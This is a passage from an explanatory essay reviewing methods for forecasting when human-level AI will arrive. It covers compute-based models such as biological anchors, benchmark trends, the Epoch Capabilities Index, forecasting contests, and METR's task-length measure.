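A year in which the field doubles its effort should probably count for more than a year in which its effort doesn't grow. Davidson therefore applied the same rule to a different unit, a 1 percent increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done. He used percentages because he thought equal percentage increases in effort bring similar amounts of progress.

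To keep the new forecast comparable with the old one, he assumed that an ordinary research field grows by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research and development from 1930 to 2014. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers rose by about 11 percent a year over two decades, and a field growing at that rate passes through about two and a half times as many 1 percent steps each year as an ordinary one. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40. The rule gives 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 percent, the same as Davidson's central figure.

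For compute, a trial is a 1 percent increase in the size of the largest training run. This definition requires an exchange rate between compute and research. Davidson took one from image recognition, where better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed result by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings, while total researcher-years doubled roughly once. He rounded the rate to five doublings of compute for one doubling of research, which makes each doubling of compute equivalent to about 3.3 ordinary years.

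The count of doublings starts from the computation one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of computation had fallen by eleven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and OpenAI had spent around $4.6 million on training GPT-3. The lower price and the higher spending together amount to about 59 doublings of compute, which count as 193 ordinary years of failure. Davidson expected the price to fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036. With that fall, compute would double 11 more times if spending on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 21 more times if it reached $100 billion. Under the rule, the chances are about 7 and 12 percent, close to the 7 and 13 percent that Davidson reports.

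His central estimate for compute was higher, at 15 percent, because he gave half the weight to versions that ignore most of the early failures. One version starts counting failures only when training runs reached 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain might perform in two weeks. Failing to build AGI in 1970 is no evidence about the chances in 2030 if AGI was impossible on the smaller machines of the time.

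| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave each unit a weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of the versions that had predicted AGI by now. This produced an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and about 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1 to 18 percent for 2036. He said he chose the weights by intuition.

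The slower of Davidson's two spending scenarios now looks much too slow. It allowed sixteen years for compute to double 11 times, which would take six years at 3.6-fold annual growth, an estimate discussed below. If compute keeps growing at that rate, his basic compute rule gives about a 10 percent chance of AGI between 2026 and 2036. That is still low, because the rule uses no information about what AI systems can do. Davidson listed this among the rule's weaknesses, and accepted that some people consider the missing information the most important evidence.

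### Biological anchors

Davidson's rule does not include an estimate of how much compute AGI would take. His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate this in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra pictured as a single trained model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she explained that she used the date when someone could afford to train such a model as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI. She thought the real date might be earlier or later.

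*Grokking Bioanchors*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, summarises the report's two halves. One estimates how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms, and the other estimates when a developer could pay for that compute.

For the first half, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce a brain. The question has several reasonable answers, so she weighted six of them and reserved the last 10 percent of the probability for the possibility that all six were far too low.

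| Anchor | Assumption about training | Weight | Median compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 15% | 10³² |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with tasks of minutes to days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
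| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with tasks of days to decades | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |

The neural network anchors receive most of the weight in the forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often on AI forecasting, explained the calculation in his 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. The calculation starts from a model that performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, comparable to a brain. At ten operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the model has 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Measurements on earlier networks show how much the training data must grow with the number of parameters, and this is used to calculate the total compute.

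The horizon is the amount of experience needed to determine whether a change to a model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might need years of experience to test a single change. Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the report. Her range was one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years.

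For the second half, Cotra extended three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest economy's output.

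Combining the two halves gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. The probability did not reach 90 percent until after 2100. The forecast spans decades because the anchors are so far apart. After 2025, her three rates combine to multiply effective compute (training compute times the gain from better algorithms) by about 2.5 each year. At that rate, effective compute takes 2.6 years to grow tenfold, so the thirteen orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors correspond to about 33 years, even before limits on prices and spending slow the growth.

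### Whether the brain constrains the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, attacked the method in a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the amount of computation evolution used is no guide to the amount engineers will need, because the two design things in completely different ways. Alexander makes the same point in his review, where he says that nematodes eating other nematodes have little in common with scientists working in a laboratory. Nematodes are the tiny worms whose brains supply the typical computing speed in the evolution anchor. Yudkowsky also expected a new method to make old estimates of the required compute irrelevant, as had happened several times before in AI.

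In the dialogue, the reply on behalf of Open Philanthropy is that the model already has a term for better algorithms, which a reader who expects faster progress can increase. Cotra held that training one huge model is an unusually brute-force approach. If researchers find a method that needs less computation, transformative AI will arrive sooner, so her estimate is a loose upper limit on how long it will take. This answers the objection about new methods fairly well, but it also implies that the median could be much too late.

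The objection about brains still stands. Davidson and Cotra worked at the same organisation, and both estimated how much computation a human brain performs while growing up. Davidson multiplied 10¹⁵ operations a second by thirty years and got 10²⁴ operations. Cotra's median for the corresponding anchor was 10²⁸, ten thousand times higher, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than nature's. Training GPT-3 had already taken close to the lower amount, and GPT-3 was nothing like a human adult.

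Averaging over several anchors helps only if at least some of them are informative. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Alexander's later writing on the subject, argues this using the example of estimating the number of car dealerships in the United States. If a calculation multiplies five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by a factor of four to five, because the errors partly cancel. But if one of the guesses has no connection to the quantity being estimated, the result can be wrong by any amount. The reply treats the evolution anchor as a sign that the whole procedure had become disconnected from what it was meant to estimate.

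Alexander replies that the strange anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and a model that keeps only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same date. This is a good defence of the average, but it is no evidence that the remaining anchor is right, and nobody will know that until someone has trained a transformative model. However, an error in the anchor matters less when compute grows quickly. If the true requirement is a thousand times higher than the estimate, the date is nearly eight years later at Cotra's rate of growth, but only about three years later if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

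### The assumption that failed

By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander reviewed her original forecast and judged that a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible. He thought Cotra had been right about much that people doubted in 2020, including the huge increase in spending on data centres and the steady improvement it produced. In his view, the forecast failed mainly because she set the growth of algorithmic efficiency far too low.

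Cotra acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, two OpenAI researchers, who retrained six image-recognition models released from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match the oldest. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers had been working directly on that test, and nobody could yet work directly on transformative AI. Later work suggested that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Even Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure would have been too slow. It corresponds to growth of about 70 percent a year, more than the 30 percent Cotra assumed but well below the 200 percent Alexander now reports.

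The newer figures come from John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later model by Davidson. That model added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox replaced the inputs with data and projections from Epoch AI, the model gave 2030. In his figures, training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, so effective compute grows 10.7-fold.

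Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, which is also Crox's figure for training compute alone. The rates in Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report imply only about 2.5-fold annual growth after 2025, although she expected faster growth before then. These differences matter because, in a simplified calculation, effective compute has to grow by eleven orders of magnitude, from the 3 × 10²³ operations used to train GPT-3 in 2020 to the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10³⁴.

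| Assumed growth | Effective compute, growth a year | Years to cover the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 2.5-fold | 28 | 2048 |
| Total that Alexander attributes to Cotra and Davidson | 3.6-fold | 20 | 2040 |
| Cotra's rates, with threefold algorithmic gains | 5.6-fold | 15 | 2035 |
| Crox's figures | 10.7-fold | 11 | 2031 |

The calculation ignores Cotra's limits on prices and spending, her faster growth before 2025 and the other anchors, yet it comes close to both her median and Crox's revised date. Correcting only the figure for algorithms removes 13 of the 28 years. Most of the remaining difference between her date and his comes from training compute, so Alexander is right to emphasize the parameter with the largest error, but he understates the other errors.

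Some critics had noticed the problem early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model depended on a few rough guesses. He mentioned the algorithmic forecast as an example, but he mainly criticized the assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for its growth rates instead of ranges. Ranges might have raised the probability of early dates, which the original model put below 10 percent.

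Yudkowsky had said that AI would come sooner than the report predicted, and Alexander agrees that he was right about the direction. Yudkowsky expected a new method to be the reason, while Alexander thinks the existing one improved faster than Cotra had assumed. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* claims the new method did arrive, as models that do more computation while answering a question. Alexander accepts that this changed some trends in 2024 but thinks the effect was too small to explain a twenty-year error. A commenter on the reply adds that such computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

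Because AGI has not arrived, Alexander's retrospective can compare the model's growth rates with data, but can compare its date only with what forecasters now believe. His corrected model agrees with them, but this is limited support because many of them are looking at the same trends. Sarma and colleagues found that models built on compute now have central estimates in the 2030s, and called for outsiders to test the models' assumptions as rigorously as those of climate models.

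### How fast compute and algorithms are improving

Training compute is the better measured of the two. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown four to five times a year since 2010, or doubled every five or six months. Crox's 3.6-fold growth is a little slower and partly reflects companies' plans. Individual data points have become less certain, because leading companies have mostly kept their training compute secret since OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4. For the newest closed models, outsiders have to infer the total from clues such as how many chips a company had and how long it used them.

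Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because researchers must compare models built years apart. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, compares three estimates for language models.

| Source of estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Time for required compute to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | About 4-fold | 6 months |
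| Gundlach and colleagues | About 3-fold | 7½ months |

The agreement is encouraging, though the estimates were made in different ways. Amodei's was a guess. Gundlach's team used the prices of openly available models and removed the part of the price decline that came from cheaper hardware. Epoch AI gave its halving time a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. With training compute growing 3.6-fold a year, that uncertainty alone means effective compute could reach the medium-horizon anchor anytime from about 2029 to 2034.

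*My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall AI progress to algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and more spending on data. In Crox's figures, algorithms account for a little under half of the doublings in effective compute. The two estimates may cover different things, since a better algorithm can produce an ability that no amount of compute would have produced with the old one, and such a gain has no obvious equivalent in compute.

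### From GPT-2 to GPT-4, and on to 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, made one of the best-known forecasts from effective compute in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He counted the orders of magnitude of effective compute between two language models, looked at how much better the later one was, and estimated when effective compute would grow by the same factor again. He did not use the brain to estimate how much compute was needed.

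| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

He also included "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as training it to follow instructions, giving it access to a computer, and letting it work on a problem for longer. He expected large gains from these changes but did not convert them into orders of magnitude.

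Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size from GPT-4 made it strikingly plausible that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

Aschenbrenner's count of inputs has held up well so far. He assumed that training compute and algorithms would each contribute about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and Crox puts the rates at 0.56 and 0.48. From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027, Crox's rates add up to 4.9 orders of magnitude, almost exactly the best guess in Aschenbrenner's essay. But both men drew on Epoch AI's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

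The inference from compute to ability is much weaker. School ages do not mark equal steps in ability, and language models do not develop in the order children do. GPT-4 could answer questions on law and medicine that few high-school students could attempt, yet it failed at some simple puzzles and could not reliably carry out a project lasting several days. It would therefore rank higher than Aschenbrenner placed it if compared with students on knowledge, and lower if compared on persistence.

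Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how accurately it predicts text. These laws make it reasonable to expect that another five orders of magnitude of compute will produce better predictions. There is no comparable law for how accurate the predictions must be before a model can choose a research question, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and decide what to try next. Aschenbrenner instead assumed that equal multiples of compute bring equal steps in ability, and that a researcher is about one step above GPT-4. He based the size of a step on his own impression of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4.

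A defender can reply that the forecast does not depend on the comparison being exact. If an AI researcher stands two such steps above GPT-4 instead of one, reaching that level takes ten orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute instead of five. At about one order of magnitude a year, that moves the date from the end of 2027 to around 2032, provided growth in compute and algorithms can last that long. This is the main reason these forecasts give short timelines even to people who distrust their endpoints. But the reply works only if some finite number of such steps is enough. If larger training runs cannot supply one of the abilities a researcher needs, extending the trend gives no date.

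*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering work 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the work and research also needs compute for experiments. By that estimate, AI was a useful assistant to researchers but not yet a replacement for them, as Aschenbrenner claimed it could be by 2027. More than a year remains before that deadline, and effective compute would grow more than tenfold in that time at the current rate.

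## Benchmark progress and how forecasts of it fared

Compute forecasts extrapolate an input to AI systems, so forecasters still have to guess how well the systems will perform. Benchmarks measure that performance. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as competition mathematics problems, with an agreed way of scoring the answers.

Forecasters use benchmarks to form an outside view in two ways. Some treat hard benchmarks as a reference class and look at how long AI systems took to master each one. Others combine many benchmarks into one score and extend its trend. Benchmark forecasts can also be checked within a few years, so they test extrapolation in a way that the compute forecasts cannot yet.

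### How long hard benchmarks last

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI says this tends to happen within one to three years, and Sarma and colleagues say leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% (August 2021) | 94.8% (January 2025) |
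| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles) | 0% (2020), 5% (2024) | 98% (2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |

The early MATH score comes from Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). The later one settled a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the early scores on the ARC puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC tests, verified the others. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported both Tier 4 results.

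The comparisons in the last two rows are less like-for-like than they seem. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Correct answers are marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise may come from the corrections. On ARC-AGI-3 the score depends heavily on the harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and manages what it can refer back to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the harness that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 percent on the same day on another harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed.

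Someone who knew only these lifetimes would expect AI to master the next hard benchmark within about three years. That forecast extends to human-level AI only if all cognitive work behaves like another benchmark, and most work differs from these benchmarks because nobody can score it automatically.

ARC-AGI-1 also shows that linear extrapolation can underestimate progress. AI's best score on the benchmark rose by 5 percentage points in four years, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that this led many people to expect meaningful progress to take years. At 1.25 points a year, AI would have needed another 76 years to reach 100 percent, but it reached 98 percent in about two years.

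### Why steady progress gives uneven scores

Scores often rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even when the underlying ability improves at a constant rate. A standard model of test results, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for an index of mathematical ability, explains why. The chance that a system answers a question correctly is

**1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))**

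where θ is the system's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong systems from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent.

Suppose all the questions on a test have the same difficulty, *a* is 1, and the ability of the best system rises by two units a year.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
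| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 4 | 98% |

A forecaster who draws a straight line through the first two scores will expect 98 percent about sixty years later, but it actually comes after four. By year 3, a forecaster can easily make the opposite mistake, because a line through the latest two scores passes 100 percent before the end of year 5.

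In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, makes a broader version of this argument. He thinks that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, and badly for tasks it can hardly do at all. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, which did not include programming, mathematics, reading comprehension or image generation, all prominent by 2025. Erdil considers Hanson's survey an example of the same error, and expects forecasters who rely on AI's current abilities to greatly underestimate the pace of progress.

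Erdil prefers to reason from the resources of the human brain about tasks AI cannot yet do. He assumes that the missing piece is a good enough learning algorithm, and that finding one will take between the compute the field has used so far, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on the compute used by evolution. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in compute by 2030 would cover 3 of the 15 and give a 20 percent chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, although he thinks other considerations push it back up. The calculation avoids the flat part of the curve, but it relies on a comparison with evolution, as Cotra's highest anchor did, and Yudkowsky's objection applies to it too.

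### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A composite score can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. Models from 2022 and 2026 may have no test in common, but they can still be compared through the overlapping tests of models from the years between.

For example, on the curve in the table above, a model that scores 88 percent on an old test and 12 percent on a new one is two units above the old test's difficulty and two units below the new one's, so the new test is four units harder. A later model that scores 50 percent on the new test is then two units better than the first model, even if it never took the old test. Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks together. It sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5,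 from August 2025, a score of 150.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Models not trained to reason this way improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* splits the record at April 2024 instead, with gains of about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the same acceleration at 90 percent.

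April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model. One likely explanation is that reasoning models brought both a sudden improvement and a steeper slope. Fitting two lines that have to meet would then put the meeting point before the improvement, because the steeper line has to extend backwards to reach the old one. The size of the acceleration is also uncertain, because the estimate depends on early models with few comparable scores. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, has an estimated score of 119, with an interval of 104 to 122. Epoch AI itself advises caution with scores from before 2023.

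The recent trend has continued so far. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, scored 162.5. At 14 points a year, the best score should have been about 166 in early September, when Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167. Estimates for recent models are uncertain by about three points either way, so this close match is only a weak test of the trend.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* contains a stronger one. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks AI can complete, its mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a coding benchmark. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a particular date. Epoch AI checked each curve's predictions against the later results, then added one more result to the early set and repeated the process. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines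 predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, and there was no sign of acceleration.

Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well on the first three, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The main comparison used forecasts only six months ahead, where such curves differ little. Over longer periods, even two straight lines can give very different forecasts. Four years after Claude Fable 5, a slope of 14 points a year gives an ECI of 218 and a slope of 6 gives 186. That 32-point gap is about as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released three years apart.

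Like other scales, the ECI has no point marked as human level, so its trend alone can't give a date for human-level AI. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own "an abstract number" and provides a curve for each benchmark that converts the value into an expected score. A forecaster can use the trend and these curves to estimate when AI will score 90 percent on a particular test, but still has to decide what counts as human-level AI.

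Adding people to the scale does not settle this. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes an attempt to do so. Most people score nearly perfectly on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single index can't represent both orderings, so the project replaced it with four scales. The result also depends on which people take the test. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics students and specialists worked in eight teams on 23 problems for four and a half hours. OpenAI's o4-mini did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined, so the human-level mark could be set above or below it.

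### The MATH contest

Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor whose group created MATH, ran the first well-known contest to forecast these scores. It opened in August 2021 on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Hypermind's forecasters predicted a score of 12.7 percent on MATH for June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, they predicted 57.1 percent and the result was about 68 percent. Both results fell in the far tail of their distributions, although Hypermind's software limited how wide those distributions could be. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of recognising images altered to mislead the model.

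The MATH miss depended partly on timing. Google published the record-breaking result on the day the forecasts came due, and the previous best was about 7 percent. One day earlier, the forecast would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Even so, the forecasters had not expected a score above 50 percent until 2025. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

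A simple trend line would probably have done no better. According to a commenter on Steinhardt's post, only two models had published results on MATH at the time, and both scored very low. A line through them would have been nearly flat. The commenter suggested looking at how fast scores rose on other new benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score went from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. That increase is close to what happened on MATH, but it is a single case chosen after the MATH result was known, and the commenter asked for data on many benchmarks.

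Forecasters did better in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared forecasts by himself and others for June 2023 with the actual results. The MATH result, 69.6 percent, was at the 41st percentile of his own distribution, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. He had looked at overall trends and also listed specific sources of improvement, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, so his success did not come from the outside view alone. Metaculus forecasters did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU.

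Some forecasters expected too much progress. The distribution shown for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* has a median of 76.3 percent for June 2023, and the result fell just below its lower quartile. A version of GPT-4 that could run code soon reached 84.3 percent, but this did not count because the contest did not allow calculators.

### The olympiad and other scored forecasts

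A 2022 tournament brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave this outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and specialists 8.6 percent. Across the olympiad and three benchmarks, superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and specialists 24.6 percent.

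The same forecasters overestimated green technology, so general caution about technology does not explain these errors. They predicted that machines would capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

The institute also compared the forecasters with a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. Neither individual forecasters nor the group's median forecast beat it. This is some of the best evidence for extrapolation over judgement, but it covers all 38 resolved questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. It is weak evidence about AI in particular, and the olympiad question had no series of past AI scores to extend.

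*LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argues that another trend would have predicted the gold medal. It starts with 20-minute tasks and allows three doublings in nine months, which gives 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes contestants have per problem. The argument was made after the medal and used data from 2025. At best, it shows that someone could have predicted the medal a few months ahead, which would not have helped a forecaster in 2022.

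Experts made a similar error more recently. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33 percent. OpenAI had released that model nine days before the survey closed, so the experts had partly misjudged what AI could already do.

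This miss is less impressive than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. If the 15 are a random sample of similar problems, solving five is compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 58 percent. With so few problems, and a new set each quarter, forecasters had little trend to extend.

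Forecasters did best in a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and inclined to expect human-level AI soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the scores at the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | After OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
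| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

Cybench is the clearest case in which extrapolating a trend might have improved forecasts. Some people who explained their low forecasts had not extrapolated from existing scores and said only that the benchmark seemed hard. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and their forecasts were too high.

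People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected it later. Cotra, whose biological anchors had given a median around 2050, came third. Accurate benchmark forecasts therefore do not settle the argument about timelines. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, and people like him can expect fast progress on benchmarks while doubting that benchmarks are good evidence about human-level AI.

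### Flawed, leaked and selected tests

Some benchmarks contain enough errors to distort a trend. In its review of the 2025 survey, Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, because other analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 percent. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so a system that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would score about 84 percent. The forecasters' 88 percent may therefore have been too high because of faulty tests, not because they overestimated the models.

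OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Such leaks raise scores because a model can remember an answer instead of working it out, and it may even pass a faulty test that way. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of leaks across widely used benchmarks. Defenders of benchmark trends can point to tests with private or newly written problems. They can also point to composite scores, which reduce the influence of any one bad benchmark but do not help if many benchmarks share a fault.

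*General capability and capabilities generally*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes that objection to the ECI. It compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The post also suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both the ECI and task length may come from a shared fault in measurement, because people develop benchmarks and models in response to each other. Epoch AI's simpler explanation is that developers began to train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check. Mathematics and programming offer many such problems, and they dominate the records that accelerated. As Epoch AI acknowledges, this explanation limits what the acceleration implies, because progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check.

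Selection affects the reference class too. Researchers want benchmarks that current models can almost do, since a test on which every model scores zero can't be used to compare them. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. If researchers drop or never build the tests on which scores stay at zero, the remaining ones will show rapid progress regardless of progress on other tasks. The altered-image benchmark in Steinhardt's contest, where progress was slower than forecast, rarely appears in accounts of surprising AI progress.

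ARC-AGI-3 is the best reply to this objection. When it was released, people could solve all of its environments and the best model scored half a percent, so its designers had not chosen tasks that AI could almost do. Models still improved rapidly within six months. But a computer can score the test, so progress on it cannot show how fast AI is improving at work that only experienced people can judge.

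Tests of the older kind are also becoming harder to build. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the researcher Greg Burnham argues that new benchmarks have to give up at least one of four conveniences: being text-only, being quick to complete, being easy to grade, and covering tasks that human experts still do better than AI. A benchmark of month-long projects graded by humans would come closer to the work that timelines are about, but each result would take longer and cost more. The short lifetimes of earlier benchmarks would also be a weaker guide to how long this one would last.

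## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI by the time skilled people need for the same work, a more familiar unit than benchmark scores or index points. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds.

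METR last updated its figures on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace lasts, AI will succeed at year-long tasks half the time by mid-2028.

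### Timing people and testing models

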